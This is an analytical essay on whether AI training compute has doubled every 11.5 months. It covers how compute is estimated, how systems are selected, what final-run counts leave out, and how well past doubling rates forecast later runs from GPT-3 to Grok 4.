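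Once there is good evidence of a break, the analyst still has to decide how much of the older data to use. Hansen cites work by Pesaran and Timmermann which found that the best window for forecasting includes everything after the break and some observations from before it, because the older data reduce the noise, although they add some bias. But elaborate rules for choosing the window gained little in simulations, and Hansen advises splitting the data at the estimated break and using only the later part. Using data back to 1957 to estimate growth in 2021 goes far beyond either recommendation.

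The growth rate after the break is somewhat uncertain, even though the evidence for a break is strong. Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 5.8 months for frontier systems since about 2018, but this falls to 5.3 months if the fitted line can jump at the break as well as change slope. If AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included, allowing a jump lowers the estimate from 6.9 months to 5.7.

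## Which systems are counted and how their compute is estimated

Including just two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, noticeably changes the estimated growth at the frontier. A doubling time therefore depends on which systems are counted as well as which dates are chosen. It also depends on analysts' estimates of how much compute each system used, because developers seldom publish that number.

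### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the design of the network and the amount of training data. A neural network consists of artificial neurons joined by weighted connections. Passing one example forward through it takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. The computer must then work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. The total is therefore

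C ≈ 3 × F × n

where F is the number of operations in one forward pass and n the number of examples the network sees during training, including repeats.

A worked example in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* is the Transformer, a 2017 translation network whose design most language models now share. Its forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10^8 operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 × 10^9 tokens in all. The estimate is

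3 × (3.1 × 10^8) × (7.5 × 10^9) ≈ 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP.

A common shortcut for language models is to count six operations per parameter (roughly, per weight) for each token. With the Transformer's 213 million parameters, this gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1.4 times as much. Most of the difference comes from about 60 million parameters in tables that turn words into numbers, which the computer looks up without doing arithmetic.

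The other method multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilization and the training time. OpenAI wrote that it had trained iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30 per cent utilization, the estimate is

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

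OpenAI disclosed the chip time, but Epoch AI had to assume the utilization and the number format. Its assumption of 30 per cent utilization should be wrong by less than a factor of two, because published rates for large language models run from 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 57 per cent for Google's LaMDA. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. Among the chips that researchers typically used in 2018, the average peak speed was about 12 times higher for 16-bit numbers than for 32-bit ones.

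Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information. For a few systems it could use both methods, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. This is the main evidence for Sevilla and colleagues' view that most of their estimates are accurate within about a factor of two. That view may be a little optimistic, because analysts can use both methods only for systems whose developers published a lot of detail.

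### When estimation errors matter

Sevilla and colleagues applied random factors to their estimates to allow for such errors, but these added very little uncertainty. A typical factor changes an estimate by about 0.17 orders of magnitude, while notable systems scatter around their trend by about 1.8. Including the random factors increases the total variation by less than 1 per cent, so even perfect compute figures would hardly have narrowed the intervals.

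However, because the random factors were independent, the published intervals do not account for errors shared by all systems from the same period. For example, if analysts assumed too high a utilization for every recent system, the fitted line would be too steep.

An error of a factor of two, or one doubling, hardly affects a growth rate measured over 64 years but can badly distort one measured over two years. At Heim's post-2012 doubling time of 6.2 months, two years contain fewer than four doublings. Counting one too many would shorten the estimated doubling time to 4.9 months, and counting one too few would lengthen it to 8.4 months.

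Compute estimates for recent frontier systems often have much larger errors than this. Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence levels, with 90 per cent intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4 is in the least certain group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. The central estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 imply a doubling every 5.6 months, but the doubling time could be anywhere from 3 to 32 months within GPT-4's interval. That is too uncertain to give a useful growth rate, although a fit to dozens of systems can still be reliable if a few of the estimates are this poor.

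When a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI may estimate its training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores and compute of well-documented models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute the model probably needed. This estimate can be too high if the developer has better algorithms, which can reach the same score with less compute. To limit this error, Epoch AI compared leading models from 2024 only with models whose efficiency was similar to or better than that of Meta's Llama 3 family.

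### Notable systems and frontier systems

A system needed to meet only one of Heim's criteria in *Transformative AI and Compute*. Sevilla and colleagues were stricter, requiring a system to involve learning, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed at least one of more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a particularly important advance or use in a notable setting. These criteria were harder to assess for systems from 2020 onwards, so they relied on their own judgement for those.

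The stricter rules changed the results only slightly. With the boundary between periods at 2012, Sevilla and colleagues' early doubling time is 1.6 months longer than Heim's, and their later one is half a month shorter. This agreement is weaker confirmation than independent data would provide, because Heim used an earlier version of the same spreadsheet.

A larger sample would probably contain more small systems, since obscure papers tend to describe experiments that use less compute. If analysts added them equally from every period, the trend line would move down without changing its slope. But Sevilla and colleagues point out that recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones. Adding mostly recent small systems would lower the late end of a trend line fitted from the 1950s and lengthen the doubling time. In the invented example, a tenfold shift between the early and late systems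 lengthened the doubling time by about a month.

Frontier systems qualify by their compute alone. Heim described AlphaFold as groundbreaking and noted that it needed less compute than earlier systems, so it counts as a notable system but not necessarily as a frontier one. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, the compute of notable systems typically differed from their trend by a factor of about 60, and that of frontier systems by a factor of about 7.

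A system counts as frontier if its training compute ranked among the ten largest so far, so the threshold for inclusion can only stay the same or rise. If developers spent two years building small, efficient systems, the frontier list would gain few entries but would not show a decline. The choice of ten matters little, because Epoch AI tried every cut-off from one to twenty and found fairly stable growth rates.

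The choice between notable and frontier systems can affect the estimated doubling time more than the precise rules for defining either group. With data through June 2020, the doubling time for notable systems is almost three months longer than for frontier systems, but with data through May 2024 the gap is less than a month. Notable systems are more useful for estimating what typical influential research requires, and frontier systems are more useful for planning the largest runs.

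### Rules for unusually small and large systems

Sevilla and colleagues also removed some systems that had used very little compute for their time. They compared each system with others published at about the same date and calculated

Z = (log C − m) / s

where m is the average log compute of those other systems and s their standard deviation. They excluded a system if Z was below −2. Their text says that the comparison covers systems within 1.5 years, while the caption of a table says two years.

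The rule removed five of the 123 systems, often from new areas such as poker and the card game Hanabi. If log compute followed a bell curve, about three of 123 systems would fall that low without being unusual in any other way. The rule removes only low-compute systems, because Sevilla and colleagues wanted to keep those with exceptionally high compute.

The rule probably also makes a long-run line slightly steeper, because it can remove small systems from the later years but hardly any from the early ones. The 19 systems from before 2010 cover 58 years, so a three-year period contains about one on average, too few to calculate a meaningful standard deviation. In a short window, such exclusions can change the rate noticeably, as they did in Heim's post-2012 fit.

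To separate large-scale systems from the rest after 2016, Sevilla and colleagues used a threshold of Z = 0.76. They also tried two lower thresholds:

| Threshold | Large-scale systems | Their doubling time | 95% interval | Doubling time of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 7.6 to 21.9 | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 7.8 to 19.5 | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 8.3 to 22.1 | 6.7 months |

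The lowest threshold adds 12 systems and lengthens the large-scale doubling time by 1.3 months, to 11.6 months. This change is small compared with the intervals. The result is close to Heim's long-run figure, but this is again a coincidence.

A stable result does not show that large-scale systems are a distinct group. If all systems formed a single bell-shaped population, 22 per cent would exceed the 0.76 threshold, and in the data 24 per cent did. At the 0.54 threshold, the figures are 29 per cent expected and 39 per cent observed, which is slightly better evidence of a distinct group but still not strong. The thresholds also move with the average system, so if large-scale systems grew more slowly than the rest, it was probably because differences in compute between systems published at the same time were shrinking.

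### Record-setters and separate fields

Fits to record-setting systems avoid any judgement about what counts as large. The table gives the full results of Sevilla and colleagues, including the period before 2009 and the intervals:

| Period | Record-setting systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 10 | 19.9 months | 14.4 to 30.4 |
| 2009–2016 | 7 | 7.2 months | 3.1 to 11.9 |
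| 2016–2022 | 7 | 8.5 months | 2.3 to 19.3 |
| 2016–2022, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 9 | 7.5 months | misprinted |

Removing the two AlphaGo programs increases the number of records, because systems that ranked below them then become the largest of their time. The last interval, as printed in the paper, can't be right because its upper end is below the central estimate. The paper also gives inconsistent doubling times for the period with both programs included, one year in its text and 8.5 months in its table.

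The records again show faster growth after about 2009 but do not rule out an 11.5-month doubling time in either later period. The evidence against that rate since 2010 comes from the larger samples. Sevilla and colleagues warn against relying on records because a single extravagant project can set a record that stands for years.

When language and vision systems are fitted separately, compute grows fast in both fields, so the overall growth was not only due to a change in the kinds of system that researchers build. A shift in the list from vision towards language would also raise compute overall, even if neither field had grown, because language systems use more. By the end of the data in 2022, the fitted line for language had reached about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, some 30 times the level of the line for vision.

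Games are the exception, because the fit to 13 game-playing systems gives a doubling time of 4.5 months with an interval too wide to show a consistent trend. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that this may be because there are too few systems, because each game is practically its own field, or because researchers had not pushed forward in games as systematically as elsewhere. The group also mixes flagship projects at large companies with much more modest work. A growth rate for machine learning in general may not apply to games, where researchers change the problem from one system to the next.

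### What the final training run leaves out

All these fits count only the final training run, partly because, as Epoch AI points out, papers rarely report the compute of earlier runs. OpenAI's counting rules, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, also left out ensembles, in which developers train several networks and combine their answers.

The omitted work now costs much more than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that 9.6 per cent of this went to the final runs of released models. Most of the rest went to running experiments, generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

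Denain and Wu checked this pattern against the accounts that two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for about 22.6 per cent of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research computing and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent without its Hailuo video models, whose training costs are particularly uncertain. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its published spending excludes hardware it owns.

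These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations could differ. Experiments often leave chips idle while researchers find errors or wait for the next run, so they may yield fewer operations per dollar than a final run. The evidence for OpenAI is also indirect. The spending figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. For GPT-4.5, it estimated the cost from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips that ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cost is $130 million using the lowest values and $1.2 billion using the highest.

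Leaving out experiments changes the estimated growth rate only if their share of development compute changes over time. No comparable figures exist for earlier decades. As a hypothetical example, if final runs used half of all development compute in 2012 and a tenth in 2024, total development compute would have grown by a factor five times as large as the factor for final runs. A doubling time of 5.9 months for final runs would then correspond to 5.4 months for all development compute.

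It is harder to decide whether to count reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a score for the results. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers have largely turned from scaling up pre-training, the initial stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning afterwards. Denain and Wu include this extra stage in their total. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, in a separate column of its main database, and much reinforcement learning could fit that description.

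Some frontier counts could miss such systems entirely. When Epoch AI studied the causes of compute growth since 2018, it dropped all models fine-tuned from an existing one. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved them for 18 months through later training alone. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but if it is true, applying that filter strictly would exclude all of these flagship models.

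Nobody outside the companies knows how large the reinforcement-learning stage has become. For OpenAI's reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025, Epoch AI assumed that it used between 1 and 30 per cent of the base model's compute. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on it as small compared with pre-training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on how this stage scales as thin. Estimates from chip time are also less reliable here, because much of the stage consists of generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. If a chip achieves 10 per cent of its peak and an analyst assumes 30, the estimate is three times the true figure.

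Generated data makes the boundary of a training run even less clear. OpenAI's 2018 analysis counted the compute AlphaGo Zero used to play games against itself to produce training data. Denain and Wu treat generating a language model's training text before the final run as separate research spending. Another company may also do the computing. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, and the operations that produced those answers would not appear in MiniMax's training compute.

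### Do the values for 1957 and 2026 measure the same thing?

The definition of training compute has stayed the same, but the kind of computation it measures has changed. The Mark I Perceptron, one of the oldest systems in Sevilla and colleagues' dataset, stored its weights as the positions of motor-driven electrical dials, so analysts can only convert its work into an equivalent number of arithmetic operations. For modern systems, Epoch AI counts an 8-bit or 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, although the chip does less work.

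Over the 69 years from 1957 to 2026, such differences would have to add up to a factor of about 300 to make a true doubling time of 13 months look like 11.5. Leaving out experiments is unlikely to have an effect that large. If the share of development compute used for final runs had fallen from all of it to a tenth over that period, and compute for final runs had doubled every 11.5 months, total development compute would have doubled every 11.0 months.

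The same changes can strongly affect a trend measured over two or three years. Suppose that total training compute grows fivefold a year for two years, while reinforcement learning goes from almost nothing to half of the total. Total compute then doubles every 5.2 months, but pre-training compute doubles every 6.6 months. Analysts who counted only pre-training could report a slowdown even though total training compute was growing as fast as before.

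## How well past growth rates predicted later training runs

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time was the first well-known growth rate to be tested as a forecast of later training runs, and it failed within three years.

### A pause that looked like an end

Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added the largest recent systems to OpenAI's chart. He counted around ten doublings between 2015 and 2018 but less than one between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 had used only about 1.5 times the compute then attributed to AlphaGo Zero. He concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. He thought that returning to it would take a training run 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The 100-fold figure understates the gap, because if compute had doubled every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, it would have reached roughly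 3,000 times GPT-3's by early 2021.

Some of Lyzhov's data points were uncertain. A reader pointed out an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, which suggested that the trend was roughly on track. That estimate assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days, each on 16 of Google's TPU processors. Lyzhov thought it was based on a misreading of an unclear blog post. Using the later scientific paper, he assumed 12 agents, each trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, and got 2.0 × 10^23. Another commenter pointed out that he had confused TPU chips with the boards that hold them, and corrected the figure to 6 × 10^22. Epoch AI now lists 1.1 × 10^23. The highest of these estimates is 40 times the lowest, which equals 18 months of growth at OpenAI's rate. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero has since fallen even further, so part of the pause may not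 have been real.

Lyzhov was right that compute was no longer doubling every 3.4 months, but rapid growth resumed after the pause. GPT-3 kept its record for about fourteen months. By April 2022 Google's PaLM had used eight times as much compute, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra that December. By that estimate, Gemini Ultra used more than 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, less than three years after Lyzhov had described what such a run would cost.

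One commenter passed on a suggestion from the writer Gwern that disruptions to supply and demand had contributed to the slowdown, so it might be temporary. The chart alone could not show whether he was right. During the slowdown, the record grew 1.5 times in 31 months, which is a doubling every 53 months. Extending that rate from GPT-3's level would have predicted a record of about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by February 2025. The actual record was roughly 700 times higher. OpenAI's old rate, applied over the same years, would have given a forecast about 70 times too high.

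### From GPT-3 to Grok 3

The two most important doubling times in *Transformative AI and Compute*, 11.5 months for the whole period and 6.2 months for the years after 2012, can both be tested against the growth in training compute from GPT-3 to xAI's Grok 3. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and is dated 28 May 2020. Grok 3 followed almost 57 months later, in February 2025, and was the first system that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The central estimate credited to Epoch AI is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

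| Doubling time | Forecast for February 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 18.0 months | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 170 times too low |
| 11.5 months | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 49 times too low |
| 6.2 months | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 times too low |
| 3.4 months | 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP | 70 times too high |

Compute actually doubled every 5.4 months between the two systems, growing 4.7-fold a year. Heim's post-2012 rate is close to this, unlike his long-run rate.

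The Grok 3 figure is uncertain because xAI has published few details. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, suggests about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for both Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, assuming each developer used around 100,000 H100 chips. With that value, the doubling time becomes 5.7 months, and the 11.5-month forecast is still 32 times too low.

The result hardly depends on Grok 3. If the record had doubled every 11.5 months from GPT-3, it would have reached GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2026, three years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The estimate of GPT-4's compute is also speculative, but PaLM's is not based on leaks, and PaLM had already used slightly more compute in April 2022 than the 11.5-month rate implied for March 2023.

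However, comparing two systems is not the same as fitting a trend, and a different starting point can change the result a great deal. The next table keeps Grok 3 as the end point.

| Starting point | Starting compute | 11.5-month forecast | 6.2-month forecast | Actual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 160 times too low | 1.1 times too high | 6.3 months |
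| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017, older estimate | 2.1 × 10^23 | 11 times too low | 8 times too high | 7.9 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, newer estimate | 6.5 × 10^20 | 3,500 times too low | 38 times too low | 4.5 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 49 times too low | 2.6 times too low | 5.4 months |
| GPT-3, counted from July 2021 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 110 times too low | 11 times too low | 4.1 months |
| PaLM, April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 23 times too low | 3.9 times too low | 4.6 months |

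The 11.5-month rate is too slow in every row, but its forecast is not always much worse than the faster one. With the older estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the slower forecast is too low and the faster one is too high, by similar factors. With the newer estimate, both are too low, the slower one by a factor of thousands.

The fifth row best matches the position of a forecaster who had just read Heim's post. Heim's dataset included GPT-3, so the first year of the main test overlaps with the data behind his rates. In July 2021, GPT-3 was still the largest system on Epoch AI's list. A forecaster projecting growth from that date would have underestimated Grok 3's compute even with the 6.2-month rate, because they would have counted the year without a new record as a year without growth.

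Epoch AI ran a similar test in 2024, extrapolating from GPT-3 to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Growth of 4 times a year gave 1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, and growth of 5 times a year gave 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. All four values are within a factor of two of the estimates for the real systems. But the analysts already knew about both models when they chose those rates, which partly explains the agreement.

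A forecaster in June 2020 could have used data showing that training compute had grown 3.2 times a year for notable systems and 6.9 times a year for frontier systems. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives 7.6 × 10^25 and 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP for February 2025. The first forecast is about six times too low, and the second is about six times too high.

Training compute then grew by a factor of 4.7 a year, which is outside the 90 per cent intervals for both rates (2.7 to 3.8 and 5.9 to 8.0). An interval around a fitted slope reflects only the uncertainty about the past average rate. It leaves out the chance that the rate will change, so it is too narrow for a forecast.

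### The closest comparison for the long-run rate

All these tests use the largest systems, but Heim fitted his line to notable systems of all sizes. A fair test of his rate would compare typical notable systems from before and after the end of his data.

Epoch AI's fit to notable systems from February 2022 to May 2024 is too uncertain to rule out an 11.5-month doubling time, but its 2025 estimate, fitted to 428 notable systems since 2010, gives some indirect evidence against one. Roughly half of those systems appeared after the middle of 2021, when Heim's data end. If compute had doubled every 5.6 to 6.2 months until then and every 11.5 months afterwards, a single line fitted from 2010 would give a doubling time of 6.6 to 7.1 months, assuming the later systems are spread evenly up to September 2025. The published growth rate is 4.4 times a year, or a doubling every 5.6 months, so growth among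 notable systems does not seem to have slowed to Heim's long-run rate.

This comparison is imperfect, though, because the definition of a notable system has changed. Epoch AI now also counts a system as notable if it cost more than a million dollars to develop. Systems that qualify this way are more likely to have used a lot of training compute, and few systems from before 2015 could have done so. The rule therefore probably makes the recent end of the trend steeper, but nobody appears to have published by how much.

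The best-performing systems offer better support for the slower rate. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A threefold increase in 30 months is a doubling every 19 months, so even the 11.5-month rate was too fast for these models. The largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller ones from competing companies.

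Between 2012 and 2023 the best systems in a field were often among the largest, so a forecaster seldom had to choose which group to track. After GPT-4 the two groups diverged, and their compute grew at very different rates. This is the most serious evidence against replacing the 11.5-month doubling time with one near six months. But the period since GPT-4 is short, and it starts with a system far larger than almost all others, which makes later growth look slow.

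### What is known about training runs in 2025 and 2026

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a leading model that fell behind the trend. Each earlier version of GPT had used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. The publication Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training compute to continue this pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025.

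Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stages of a training run. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

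OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But the methods required many experiments and specially prepared training data, and both take longer with a larger model. Competitors were ahead in coding, so OpenAI had reason not to wait. The final training run of its main model became smaller, but its overall computing did not shrink. Projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

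Starting from GPT-4's compute, doubling every 11.5 months gives about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and doubling every 6.2 months gives about 5 × 10^26. If GPT-4.5 used 3 × 10^26, GPT-5 must have fallen short of the faster forecast. It may have been close to the slower one, but no figure for GPT-5 has been published.

The largest run of that summer, Grok 4, followed the faster rate more closely. Its 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about what a doubling every 5.8 months from GPT-3 would produce, but that figure is also quite uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI increased training. At about 10^15 operations per second, the chips could perform at most 8.9 × 10^26 operations in that time. To reach 5 × 10^26, they would have to achieve 56 per cent of their peak, near the top of the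 range for published language-model runs. At 35 per cent, the total would be 3.1 × 10^26. Because the Grok 4 estimate relies on details of Grok 3, the two systems do not independently confirm the trend.

Hardly anything is public about the largest training runs since then. A summary that Epoch AI had online in September 2026 listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. The summary may have been out of date, since it also put the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips, while Epoch AI's dashboard for November gives 1.5 million. There seems to be no published estimate of the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI ranked as the two most capable models in November. None of the ten pieces that Epoch AI released between 4 November and 3 December estimates the training compute of a closed model from 2026.

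Two forecasts cannot be checked yet. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship, which it called GPT-6, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon take up most of a training run, and further growth would require larger runs. Epoch AI has also projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Counting them requires estimating their training compute, which is difficult when developers don't disclose details.

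The available hardware limits how large a training run can be. A 90-day run on a data centre equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, at 30 per cent of peak, would use 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, seven times as much as Grok 4. Extrapolating from GPT-3 gives 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026 if compute doubles every 6.2 months, and 3.4 × 10^25 if it doubles every 11.5 months. Grok 4 used about 15 times the slower forecast nearly a year and a half before that date. It is not known whether any run has reached the faster forecast, but a single site could now do it.

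### How forecast errors grow

Forecasts of rapidly changing technologies often go badly wrong over five years, so judging a 49-fold error requires knowing how large such errors usually are. The best evidence comes from hindcasting, in which researchers fit a trend to data from before a past date and compare its forecast with what happened afterward.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared forecast and actual costs for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They measured each error as the absolute difference between the logarithms of the two costs. The square root of this error grew linearly, by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead, so the error itself grew by more with each year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and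 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained where such errors come from. They described the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the value moves by a steady amount μ plus a random shock n, and the effect of each shock is permanent. If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the variance of one year's shock, is approximately

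τ + τ²/m

The first term is the accumulation of future shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew μ exactly. The second comes from error in the estimate of μ. It is small for short forecasts but exceeds the first when the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

With 64 years of data and a five-year forecast, the terms are 5 and 0.4. With nine years of data, roughly what Heim had for the period after 2012, they are 5 and 2.8. If growth had one constant rate, the longer record would give the better forecast.

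These formulas can show roughly how surprising the 49-fold miss should be. In data on 53 improving technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that those that improved faster tended to have larger shocks. A doubling every 11.5 months is an improvement rate of 0.72 a year in natural logarithms, between hard disks at 0.58 and DNA sequencing at 0.84. At that rate, their fitted relation gives a typical yearly shock of 0.57, or a factor of 1.8. They also found that a shock in one year tended to carry over into the next. With the carry-over that best matched their data, the typical errors, one standard deviation in either direction, would be as follows.

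| Years ahead | With 64 years of data | With 9 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 1.8 |
| 5 | factor of 5.7 | factor of 7.9 |
| 10 | factor of 14 | factor of 32 |
| 20 | factor of 53 | factor of 450 |

By this standard, a 49-fold error over the 57 months from GPT-3 to Grok 3 is about 2.3 standard deviations. If the true average doubling time were 11.5 months, an error at least that large in either direction would happen roughly one time in forty. This is strong evidence against the 11.5-month rate but does not quite rule it out. The 6.2-month forecast missed by only a factor of 2.6, well within the normal range.

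The calculation assumes that shocks to training compute are as large as shocks to costs, but nobody has shown that the two behave the same way. The cost figures are yearly averages for a product, while a single company sets each record in training compute, and the record can jump tenfold in a few months. If shocks to training compute are larger, the forecast's miss is less surprising.

Hindcasting also provides some support for using long records. When Farmer and Lafond increased the data behind each forecast from 4 years to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they would if growth rates were constant. Some of the technologies had clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. A defender of the 11.5-month figure could reasonably cite this as evidence against discarding old data too quickly.

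But 16 years is much shorter than 64. Only one of the series, 79 years of American milk prices, was longer than 40 years. Farmer and Lafond mention long-term studies of computers that found improvement sped up, and they suggest that a constant exponential may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less. They also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because these showed no significant improvement, so their results apply to technologies already known to have a trend.

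The earlier study also compared Moore's law, in which cost falls with time, with Wright's law, in which cost falls as total production accumulates. Their forecasts were almost equally good because production of nearly every technology had grown exponentially. The forecasts would have differed if production had stopped growing, but Nagy and colleagues had few examples of falling production to test this. Similarly, a forecast of training compute based only on the date has worked fairly well since 2012, but developers' spending rose exponentially over that period, so that record is little guide to what would happen if spending levelled off.

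### What would vindicate the 11.5-month rate

Someone defending the law could reply that five years is short compared with 64. The long-run rate has held despite decades of much slower growth, so a few years of faster growth might be another temporary deviation.

The claim that training compute has doubled every 11.5 months on average is hard to refute, because five more years of data can barely change the average. Suppose the average doubling time over the 64 years to 2021 was exactly 11.5 months. If compute then doubled every 5.4 months for five years, growing about 2,200-fold, the average would fall to 10.6 months. If compute didn't grow at all in those five years, the average would rise to 12.4 months. A forecast that the average will stay near 11.5 months would be right in either case, so it is almost useless for planning a data centre.

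To be more useful, the claim has to specify what happens after compute deviates from the trend. One possibility is that compute returns to a fixed line, so a period of fast growth must be followed by one in which doubling takes longer than 11.5 months. If the line is drawn from GPT-3, the largest training run would be back on it in about August 2030 if no run exceeded Grok 4 before then. Such a halt would be surprising given the hardware already in operation. If growth instead slowed after Grok 4 to a doubling every 18 months, the return would take until about 2039.

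The other possibility is a random walk, in which compute keeps its past gains and only the growth rate returns to normal. For this to be right, training compute would have to start doubling about every 11.5 months and continue for many years. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to slow the growth of compute, so a doubling time near 11.5 months is quite possible at some point. But passing through 11.5 months on the way to 18 would not support the law. The doubling time would have to settle near 11.5 months, and the evidence would be stronger if it returned there after moving away in either direction.

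Data on notable systems could provide useful evidence fairly soon, because a fitted growth rate becomes much more precise as the period it covers lengthens. The 2024 fit starts in February 2022, and extending it to early 2027 should narrow its uncertainty interval enough to distinguish a doubling time of 11.5 months from one of 6.2 months. The result would support the 11.5-month claim only if the interval included 11.5 months and excluded 6.2, and if the systems were not selected for their cost.
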